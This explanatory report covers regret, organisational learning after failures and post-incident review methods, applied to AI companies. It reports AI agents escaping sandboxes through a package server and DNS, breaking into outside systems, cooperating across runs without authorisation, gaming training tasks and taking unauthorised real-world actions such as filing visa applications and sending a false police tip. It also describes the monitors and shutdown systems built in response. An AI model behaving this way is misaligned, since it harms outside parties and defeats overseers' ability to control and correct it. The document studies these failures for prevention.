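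People can also avoid regret in ways that don't improve their decisions, commonly by choosing whatever is easiest to defend. In 1992 Simonson asked consumers to consider how much they might regret a purchase before making it, and they became more likely to pick well-known brands. Shefrin and Statman had made a similar point about investors in 1985. They argued that investors blame themselves when shares in an unusual company fall, but see a fall in IBM's shares as bad luck. An AI company that adopts the same precautions as its rivals gets some of this protection from regret, even if those precautions are weak.

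Managers can also pass the decision to somebody else, put it off, or avoid learning about the options they rejected. Zeelenberg and Pieters list these among the ways people deal with anticipated regret. An outside evaluator may find faults that the company's own staff missed, but a manager can also hire one to have somebody to blame. Avoiding information is worse, because a manager who doesn't want to find out that a release was a mistake has a reason not to measure its effects. This protects the manager's feelings but keeps others from learning from the result.

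Experienced regret also depends heavily on the outcome, so people can regret a sound decision that turned out badly. In a 2002 study, Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people how much regret a football coach would feel after a defeat. If the team had been winning before, people expected a coach who had changed the lineup to feel more regret than one who had left it alone, but if the team had been losing, they expected the opposite. A recent failure makes doing nothing feel like the greater mistake, whether or not a change would help.

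This can lead a company to overcorrect. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of product updates have a serious fault. Suppose the managers respond to one bad update by delaying every later release. Using the same figures, each delay costs 1 unit and averts an average loss of 0.02 × 20 × 0.5, or 0.2 units, so the company loses an average of 0.8 units per update. Over 50 updates, that adds up to 40 units, twice the 20 units lost to the original fault. A single bad update is weak evidence that the 2 per cent estimate was wrong, but the policy may be sensible if other evidence shows that faults are much more common.

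People can also learn too narrow a lesson from regret. In a 1999 experiment by Creyer and Ross, participants played salespeople who bid for a large order and learned that they had lost it. The more they regretted their bid, the more that regret affected their next one, but it did not affect their answers to four other questions about risk. A company that regrets leaving open one route out of its sandbox might check that route carefully for years and still neglect the next weakness.

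Asking managers to imagine their future regret does not reliably solve these problems, because their answer depends on how far ahead they look. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports experiments on consumers' real choices in which thinking about short-term regret led people to choose work or thrift over pleasure, while thinking about long-term regret led them to indulge themselves. A manager who imagines next week's headlines may likewise reach a different decision from one who imagines looking back in ten years. A fairer question would cover both possible mistakes, releasing too early and waiting too long, over the same period.

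### From the laboratory to managers

Most of this research is about students and consumers who made small choices alone and quickly learned the result. Managers at an AI company decide in groups, with other people's money and safety at stake, and may wait months to learn the result. Regret depends on feeling responsible, so when everyone in a group approved a release, nobody may regret it much.

The psychologists Janis and Mann proposed in 1977 that people anticipate regret mainly when no option is clearly best, when bad results could follow almost at once, when people who matter to them care about the decision, and when they expect to learn more about what they might gain or lose. A decision about whether to release an AI system meets some of these conditions. But missing a launch date can cause regret immediately, while a rare, serious fault may take a year to appear, so if their account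 is right, anticipated regret will often favour the launch.

Making people think about regret does not always change what they do, even in large studies outside the laboratory. *Anticipated Regret to Increase Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2015) reports a Scottish trial in which O'Carroll and colleagues randomly divided 60,000 adults who were due to receive a home test for bowel cancer. One group got a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they would regret not returning the test. About 57 per cent of that group returned the test, the same as in the groups without those questions. Many people probably never filled in the questionnaire, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of posting one than about regret itself. But a company that added a line about regret to its release form could easily have the same problem.

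The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI development than their size. Managers, like other people, probably avoid mistakes they expect to find out about and prefer choices they can defend. There is much less reason to think that a δ of 0.5 from laboratory games describes a release committee, or that regret after one incident would last through a change of staff. Zeelenberg and Pieters admit that researchers know almost nothing about how well people's strategies for preventing regret work, even among consumers.

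## Whether organisations change after failures and near misses

An organisation can rewrite a procedure, move staff or rebuild equipment after a failure even if none of its managers feels any regret, and managers who deeply regret a failure can still change very little. Research on rocket launches, drug companies and NASA suggests that organisations learn from serious failures, but often too narrowly, and that the lessons fade. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026, and by December there were a few months of evidence on what had changed.

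### Rockets and medicines

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied how the number of past successes and failures at organisations that launch rockets into orbit affected the chance that their next launch would fail. Past failures reduced that chance more than past successes did. What organisations learned from failure also faded more slowly than what they learned from success, and they learned more from large failures than from small ones.

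How quickly an organisation forgets what it learned matters a great deal over several years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year it keeps 90 per cent of what it learned from a failure but only 60 per cent of what it learned from a success. After five years, it still has 59 per cent of what it learned from the failure and 8 per cent of what it learned from the success.

Nobody can assign rocket failures at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. For example, an organisation that fails repeatedly may give up launching, which would leave mostly good learners in the data. AI agents' failures can also be harder to notice than rocket failures, and an organisation can't learn much from a failure it hasn't noticed. Everyone at a launch site knows when a rocket has failed, but OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

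*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) found that drug companies focused on safety after a serious error and made fewer errors. Their attention then drifted back to developing new products, and the risk of another serious error rose. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the months just after an incident are a poor time to judge whether a change will last, because almost any company would look careful then.

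### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw and a review by other experts. In one version, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and much worse after the loss.

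In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. They all had the same estimate of the chance of damage, but those who knew that earlier drives in bad weather had ended well were more likely to take the risk. Knowing about these near misses seems to have made the same risk feel less dangerous.

A near miss should often raise an organisation's estimate of the risk. Suppose a sandbox is either sound, in which case agents escape in 1 per cent of runs, or leaky, in which case they escape in 20 per cent. In both cases, one escape in ten does damage. The staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that the sandbox is leaky, and then an agent escapes without doing damage. Because an escape is 20 times as likely from a leaky sandbox, the probability that this one is leaky rises to 69 per cent. But if the staff record only that the run ended without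 damage, they lose almost all of this evidence, and the probability falls slightly, to 9.8 per cent, because harmless runs are a little more common with a sound sandbox.

OpenAI had several chances to learn this way from what its agents did in May and June, when no damage was apparent. Its decision to let the June run continue is consistent with near-miss bias, but it could also have a simpler explanation, such as staff being too busy to look further.

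### How NASA got used to damage

NASA repeatedly treated near misses as reassurance before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas reached one of the rings and damaged it, which engineers had not expected. They studied the damage and decided it was tolerable, and NASA kept flying. In April 1985 gas burned through one ring and damaged the backup behind it, but the shuttle returned safely. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint on one of *Challenger*'s boosters failed and all seven people aboard died.

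In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules and approved each new kind of damage through formal reviews, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to protect the schedule. If she is right, threatening managers with punishment would have done little good, since they believed the risk was acceptable. It would have helped more to write down, before the first flight, how much damage would ground the shuttle.

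NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Later that year, the *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures, although the original design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. NASA had gradually come to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece had struck one of *Atlantis*'s boosters, and NASA kept launching shuttles while engineers were still studying the cause.

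After the *Challenger* accident, NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the booster joints and set up a new safety office. No joint failed again, and the next 87 flights landed safely. But the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. Safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. The programme's budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in roughly a decade, and managers were under pressure to meet a fixed date for the space station. Engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia*'s wing had to prove that they needed them, much as engineers before the *Challenger* launch had felt they had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

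After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, NASA had difficulty fixing even the immediate technical fault, which was foam breaking off the external fuel tank. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, after two and a half years of work, another large piece of foam came off, and NASA waited another year before the next flight.

Something similar may happen in AI development when a safety system raises many alarms. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for too long. This could be normalisation of deviance, or just the usual mistakes people make when reading a long list of alerts. To tell which, an incident reviewer would need to know whether staff accepted worse and worse tasks over time.

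### What the companies changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company first responded to the breach by no longer running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

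OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause, the breach and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI classes as critical in its safety policy. The pause is therefore poor evidence of how the company responds to an incident alone.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring now covers hacking tests like the one that led to the breach. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, a substantial overhead that recurs with every run.

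OpenAI's new escalation rules address the failures of May and June more directly. In its technical report, OpenAI promised to define which behaviour staff must report upwards, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents in separate runs. It also promised to settle who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Under such rules, the staff who saw the message board would have had to report it. But much of this was still a plan on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting its main safety policy that month.

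Anthropic paused its own and outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It built a classifier that detects and blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access. The lack of this easy check allowed the incidents Anthropic reported in July. By 31 August, most of the paused work had resumed.

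Some of the changes that Anthropic described that day began before the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy among the changes after the incidents. Anthropic says the transfer was part of an effort that began in early April, and that by early summer most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The teams had strengthened the company's own systems, but the July incidents happened in an outside tester's environment, and Anthropic says the work did not cover evaluations.

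In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to score well without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several models already on sale, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that bad training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how many incidents the April freeze prevented, because a real training run contains a much smaller share of such tasks.

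### Old events and new ones

Both companies disclosed more incidents after their reforms, but most of these incidents were old, so the disclosures do not necessarily mean that the reforms failed. The earliest of the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action, such as using a simple software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Anthropic had found these cases only in late September, according to Ghaffary (*Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

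| What happened | Date of the event | Made public | Before or after the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models uploaded files to public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | September 2026 | Before |
| An Anthropic model submitted real visa applications | May and August 2026 | October 2026 | May before, August uncertain |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | October 2026 | Before |
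| An OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | September 2026 | After |

It is hard to tell whether the visa applications in August came before or after Anthropic's new controls, because the company was introducing those controls throughout the month. Anthropic says all the cases it has found of these four kinds had minimal real-world effects, and it considers them much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

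A rise in reported incidents can be a sign of progress. Suppose agents break their limits 20 times a month and a company notices 10 per cent of cases, so it reports two. If reforms halve the cases to 10 but better monitoring catches 60 per cent of them, it reports six. Anyone who counted only the reports would think the problem had tripled. Researchers can avoid this mistake by sorting incidents by the date they happened, and by searching old and new transcripts with the same monitor.

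### The incident of 20 September

The incident on 20 September is the clearest test of OpenAI's reforms because it happened about two months after the breach. A research model in training gained limited internet access through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS requests to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had said 25 days earlier that it was removing internet access from its research clusters, so its new defences had either failed in the same place as the old ones or were not yet complete there.

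By the end of September, OpenAI was responding much better than it had to the warnings of June and early July, when it carried on or restarted within days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitor caught the later episode. Although this escape was smaller, the company stopped far more work, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

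Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a central system that must approve every research job's requests for more model output. If someone orders a job to stop, the system blocks its requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it works again. On 19 July, by comparison, responders began stopping the runs more than five hours after an alert. Control Room makes it quicker to carry out a decision to stop, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when the people responsible decided not to stop.

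OpenAI has since tried to break its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company's agents found, among other things, ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Agents had exploited the last two kinds of weakness in the summer. Finding them in a deliberate test is far better than finding them after a breach, but it also suggests that a new environment will have its own weaknesses, which a company would probably miss if it checked only the routes agents used last time.

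### Why the companies paused

The companies present their pauses as lessons learned. The best evidence for this is that both stopped work before they were under much public pressure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, describes letting some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured, so the company withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. Anthropic's discarded training in February and its freeze in April also came before the summer's scandals. However, these are the companies' own accounts, and companies are more likely to publish cases where they stopped than cases where they didn't.

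Legal risk is another possible reason. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, too late to explain the pauses of August and September, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a lawsuit after the breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the company as under pressure when it announced agreements with four outside evaluators that week. The lawsuit probably didn't cause those agreements, which must have taken time to negotiate. OpenAI linked them to promises it had made in a White House accord. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI had promised more in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees.

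Public pressure and commercial interest are harder to rule out. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

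TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training. It points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that the documents for Anthropic's share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day. This is good reason not to treat the announcement as proof that the company gave something up. It is weaker evidence that there was no delay, since, as the blog concedes, a false statement to investors can bring serious legal trouble.

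All of these motives could have applied at once, and a precaution taken for a selfish reason can still protect people. The motive matters mainly because it helps predict what the company will do later. A company that acts because of publicity has less reason to continue once reporters lose interest, and one that fears lawsuits may focus on what looks best in court. A company that has learned something should also improve work that outsiders never see. Evaluators' access is important because this improvement is otherwise hard to check from outside.

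### What lasting change would look like

Researchers could first check whether the new resources are still there in August 2027. OpenAI's monitoring is convenient to check because the company has given a rough figure for its running cost. If agents behave well for a year, managers will be tempted to cover fewer runs, as NASA's budget shrank during a long series of safe flights. A cheaper monitor would not be a bad sign if it caught as much. Anthropic's staff transfers need the same check, because temporary transfers can fix known faults but somebody has to stay to look for new ones. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers in the spring and let teams return once they had met their targets. In the autumn it moved dozens more to safety and related work, with over 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

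Another sign would be fewer repeats of the same cause, though the count depends on how broadly people define the cause. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a package server in July and through DNS in September. A reviewer who counts each technical flaw separately would find no repeat, while one who counts "an agent in a sandbox reached the internet" would find the same failure twice in three months. The broader count is more useful here. NASA never lost another shuttle to a booster joint, but it lost one to a different fault after years of accepting damage. Companies should set the categories in advance so they can't later describe each incident as something new.

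A few months without a serious escape would be only weak evidence of improvement. If serious escapes happen at random about once every two months, the chance of going three months without one is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent, even with no improvement. The chance of going a year without one is e^(−6), or about a quarter of 1 per cent. By early December, fewer than three months had passed since the September incident, and new models were arriving all the time, so even a perfect record since then would not prove much.

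The most convincing sign that a company has changed would be a decision that costs it revenue. OpenAI made such a decision when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. The delay cost only a few weeks of sales, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It worked as intended if the new model met the criteria that its predecessor had failed, but achieved little if OpenAI relaxed them, so the test results for the two models matter more than the dates.

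Employees of both companies told Axios that newer, unreleased models were harder to control and that some might never reach the public, according to Exame. Neither company had announced that it would cancel a model. Cancelling a finished model would be far more expensive than postponing one, and much harder to dismiss as publicity.

Anthropic's delay may also set it back against competitors. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. But he admits that the smaller research projects still under way will make up some of the lost time. He also says Anthropic will wait longer if its security is not good enough by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original delay, because by then the company would be holding up a run that its staff and investors expected to start.

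## Methods of post-incident review

The changes an organisation makes after an incident depend partly on how far back its reviewers look and whom they are willing to question. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach led to new escalation rules. If the reviewers had looked only at the flaws in the package server, they would probably have recommended little more than patches.

A post-incident review is an organised inquiry into what happened, why, and what should change. The best-known methods range from a half-hour conversation to an investigation that takes months. A premortem differs in that a team imagines a failure before it makes the decision.

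### Five whys and root cause analysis

The simplest method comes from Toyota. Reviewers ask why the problem happened, then why that answer was true, and continue until they reach a cause they can fix, usually after about five questions. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that was dry because the oil pump was drawing too little oil. The pump's shaft had worn down because there was no filter to keep metal scraps out. Adding a filter removed the cause, whereas replacing only the fuse would have restarted the machine for a while.

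A review that traces a single chain of causes usually produces one remedy, which suits a machine with a single fault. But most questions about an incident have several true answers, and the reviewers follow only one. Two teams can review the same incident and reach different causes, and each will be tempted to stop at a cause it already knows how to fix.

Root cause analysis is a general term for inquiries into underlying causes, and five whys is one technique for it. In hospitals, a small team usually collects records, interviews the people involved and builds a timeline. It compares what happened with what should have happened, identifies the causes, and recommends changes. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) treats root cause analysis as a normal part of responding to a cyberattack. It advises organisations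 to share many lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery can take weeks or months.

The name "root cause analysis" suggests that each incident has one root cause, which is rarely true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, calls this belief "root cause seduction" and says it creates an illusion of control. Investigators usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical fault, and the organisation keeps fixing symptoms while the same accident recurs.

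### Reason's layers of defence

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is a mistake by somebody close to the event and has almost immediate effects. A latent failure starts with a designer or manager and may go unnoticed for years. Reason later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an incident occurs when the holes in all the slices line up.

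Reviewers who use this model list the defences that should have stopped the incident, work out how each one failed, and look for earlier decisions that weakened it. In the Hugging Face case, the defences included the sandbox, the monitoring and the on-call staff. The advice on 27 June to let the run continue was an active failure, and the lack of a clear rule about which behaviour staff had to report was a latent one.

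The Swiss cheese model gives reviewers a good reason to look beyond the last person who made a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the holes in the defences appear or line up. It can also make the defences seem independent when they may share one weakness, as OpenAI's missed chances to stop the breach may have.

### The Army's after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, a medical article on debriefing, the review replaced critiques in which senior leaders lectured their units, usually in a negative tone. In *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, Garvin (2000) describes the Army as one of the few organisations to have made this kind of group reflection routine.

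The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the discussion into four parts. The group goes over what it planned to do, establishes what happened, decides what went well or badly, and works out how to do the task differently next time. A facilitator asks open questions, and in small units everyone takes part. The group also decides who is responsible for each change.

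A formal review takes weeks to plan and needs observers who note the time of each event. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon's review and about two hours for a battalion's. An informal review needs almost no planning or equipment. In one example from the guide, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post reconstructs the fight using pinecones to represent its members.

In *After Action Reviews*, Salter and Klein (2007) observed 40 reviews at an Army training centre and found that even many of the best facilitators gave too much information and turned the discussion into a lecture. Some relied too heavily on prepared slides. The group also judges its performance against the commander's intent, so it might conclude that it carried out a bad plan well. Participants also need to know what was meant to happen, which may not be written down for an AI release.

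### Google's blameless postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident's impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. Teams decide in advance which events require one, such as any data loss or monitoring failure. Senior engineers check the draft for completeness, and the team shares it as widely as is useful. To keep the postmortem blameless, the writers look for causes without accusing any person or team. They assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

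A later Google chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, examines a real outage. Engineers ran a tool to retire one rack of machines, then ran it again because part of the process had failed. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as every machine of that type. It erased their disks worldwide within minutes. Other data centres took over, so users noticed only a slight delay, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

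The chapter contrasts a bad write-up of this outage with a good one. The bad one blames an engineer and proposes to make people "less error-prone". In the good one, every action has an owner, a priority and a verifiable result, such as a rule that no single operation may affect machines across certain boundaries. Google says a similar fault three years later did far less damage because of the changes it had made.

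A postmortem achieves little if nobody completes the actions it recommends. Google warns that rewarding people only for writing postmortems can leave those actions undone. Engineers tend to recommend changes to the systems they run, since they understand those systems and can change them.

### AcciMap and CAST

AcciMap and CAST extend a review to the people who set the budgets, rules and deadlines. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* traces this systems approach to accidents back to the early twentieth century. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the limits of safe operation, although none of their decisions looks dangerous. He used the example of a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The ship's designers, the people who ran the harbour and those who planned the timetable had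 each made choices without seeing how those choices would combine.

To draw an AcciMap, reviewers divide a page into levels, with government at the top, then regulators, company management, day-to-day supervision, the actions of staff, and finally the equipment. They place each decision or event at its level and draw arrows to the things it contributed to. The map can show a link between a budget cut and a broken alarm, but each arrow represents only a judgment that one thing influenced another. The method has no fixed categories, so two teams can draw quite different maps, which are hard to compare or combine.

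The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) from the theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, organisation or piece of software responsible for keeping something within limits. It acts on its picture of the situation, which can be wrong if the information it receives is late, missing or misleading.

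Reviewers first describe the loss, the hazard behind it and the timeline. They then draw the control structure, showing who directs whom and what information comes back. For each controller involved, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and why its action made sense to it at the time. If the controller is an AI agent, much of the evidence comes from transcripts. Next they look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or a recent reorganisation. Finally, they recommend changes and plan how to check that the changes work.

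Asking why an action made sense to the controller helps counter hindsight bias, because reviewers have to reconstruct what the controller knew then. But the method takes a lot of time and needs trained reviewers who can question senior people. It also tends to produce a long, unranked list of recommendations.

### One incident, three reviews

Suppose a company is preparing an update to an AI assistant that answers health questions. On Wednesday, two testers write in a comment box that the new version too readily tells people they can stop taking prescribed medicines. The update passes every automatic test, and the release manager approves it on Thursday. By the time the company restores the old version on Sunday, several users have stopped taking medicines they needed and become ill.

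A team using five whys might produce this chain:

1. Why did users become ill? The assistant told them they could stop taking their medicines.
2. Why did the company release that version? It had passed every automatic test.
3. Why did it pass? No test covered advice about stopping medicines.
4. Why not? Nobody added such tests when the assistant began answering health questions.
5. Why not? No team was responsible for keeping the tests up to date.

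The team recommends giving somebody that job and ends its analysis there. This is good advice and would probably have prevented the incident. But the analysis leaves out the testers, because the second answer was about the automatic tests. If the team had answered that the release manager approved the update despite two objections, it would have reached a different conclusion. It would also need a separate chain of questions to explain why the harm lasted three days.

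Engineers writing a blameless postmortem would find the missing tests too, but their timeline would also show that complaints began on Thursday night and that the company's alerts covered only crashes. They would notice that the approval page displayed test scores but not testers' comments. They might recommend an alert for complaints about medical harm, a faster way to restore the old version, and an approval page that blocks a release until somebody has answered every written objection. They would give each recommendation an owner and a deadline.

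The engineers would probably stop at the approval page. They assume the release manager made a reasonable decision given the information on that page, so they have little reason to ask why someone under deadline pressure was deciding alone.

Reviewers using CAST would interview more people, and might find the following.

| Controller | Action | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Wrote comments but took the matter no further | The form had no way to stop a release, and nobody had answered their earlier comments |
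| Release manager | Approved the update | The scores were good, and the head of product had refused the last four requests for a delay |
| Head of product | Refused those delays | Weekly reports listed late releases but not testers' objections |
| Chief executive | Tied bonuses to release dates | There had been no serious incidents, so testing seemed to be working |

The reviewers would recommend letting the head of testing delay a release for up to a week unless the chief executive overrules the decision in writing. They would also want bonuses that don't depend on release dates, and a monthly report to the chief executive on testers' objections. Their analysis stops at the chief executive because they set the boundary of the control structure there. They could also have asked what investors expected or why no regulator required a test.

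CAST looks best here partly because the invented company's problem involved authority. If the only problem had been a forgotten test, the reviewers might have spent weeks using CAST to find what they could have found in half an hour with five whys. A company could reasonably use a quick method for most events and save CAST for events that could have caused severe harm or that keep recurring. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) similarly advises operators to decide which incidents to investigate, and to include near misses in that decision.

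### Evidence that reviews work

Most of the evidence is about debriefs, which are short discussions like the after-action review. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples, totaling 2,136 people or teams. Debriefs improved performance with an effect size (*d*) of 0.67. Three samples had much larger effects than the rest, and without them *d* was 0.54. The average debrief lasted 18 minutes.

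Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe a *d* of 0.67 as a 25 per cent improvement. Their percentages match the change in rank that each *d* implies. With this *d*, an average person who had debriefs would do better than about 75 per cent of people who had none, compared with 50 per cent if debriefs made no difference. The figure does not mean that people who had debriefs made 25 per cent fewer mistakes.

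Debriefs with a facilitator had a larger effect (*d* = 0.75) than those without one (*d* = 0.25), but only two samples clearly lacked a facilitator. Debriefs meant to improve a team seemed to work much better when researchers measured the team's results (*d* = 1.20) than when they measured each member's (*d* = 0.41). However, two of the three unusual samples measured team results, and without them the *d* for team results falls to 0.55.

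*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an overall effect size of *d* = 0.79. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.67 because it includes outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes as well as performance. Reviews worked better when they focused on whoever was meant to improve, whether an individual or a team, and when people could consult an objective record such as a video. Highly structured reviews did better than looser ones in the military but not in healthcare.

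The two analyses differ on facilitators. Keiser and Arthur found that team reviews worked best when the team led its own discussion. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, adds that reviews of one person's performance worked better when an expert led them. The later result deserves more weight because the earlier one rests on only two samples.

Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, and ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of the 2013 analysis as only modest because its studies varied so much. Forty of the analysis's 46 samples came from simulated tasks, but the six from real work had a *d* of 0.56, so the benefit does not seem limited to simulations.

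Research on debriefs is good evidence for holding short reviews after routine evaluations and releases, but it is much less informative about reviews of serious incidents. In a typical debrief study, the same people soon do a similar task again and can make the needed changes themselves. After a serious AI incident, the next one may be months away and look different, and preventing it may take money or authority that the reviewers don't have.

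Root cause analysis in hospitals is a closer comparison, but the evidence for it is weaker. US hospitals have had to analyse their most serious incidents since the late 1990s. In 2017 Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 of these analyses from one medical centre. The most common remedy was training, and the same kinds of incident kept happening despite repeated analyses. In 2020 Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found only two that showed an improvement in patient safety.

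These results don't prove the analyses are useless. If a hospital has four serious incidents one year and three the next, nobody can tell whether a review prevented one or the hospital was lucky. But hospitals have had decades to produce good evidence, and they have more incidents to learn from than any AI company. The Energy Institute reports that international regulators also doubt how well organisations learn from incidents, and want more rigorous analyses that reach underlying causes.

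### Blame and responsibility

Google keeps blame out of its postmortems because engineers who expect public shaming may hide facts that others need to prevent a repeat. Other fields offer some support for this reasoning. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of methods that hospitals could adopt, quotes a firefighter who valued after-action reviews because they let people speak "without retribution". In 1996 Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them.

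In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to several hundred. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the promise of protection may not explain the whole increase.

But the blameless method assumes that everyone did the right thing with the information they had, and therefore that nobody ignored a good warning. A reviewer of missed opportunities needs to find out whether that is true. An invented scene in Google's own advice shows the problem. A vice-president says that somebody must have known beforehand that the idea was bad, and asks why the staff didn't listen to that person. An engineer replies by asking more generally whether there were any warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them.

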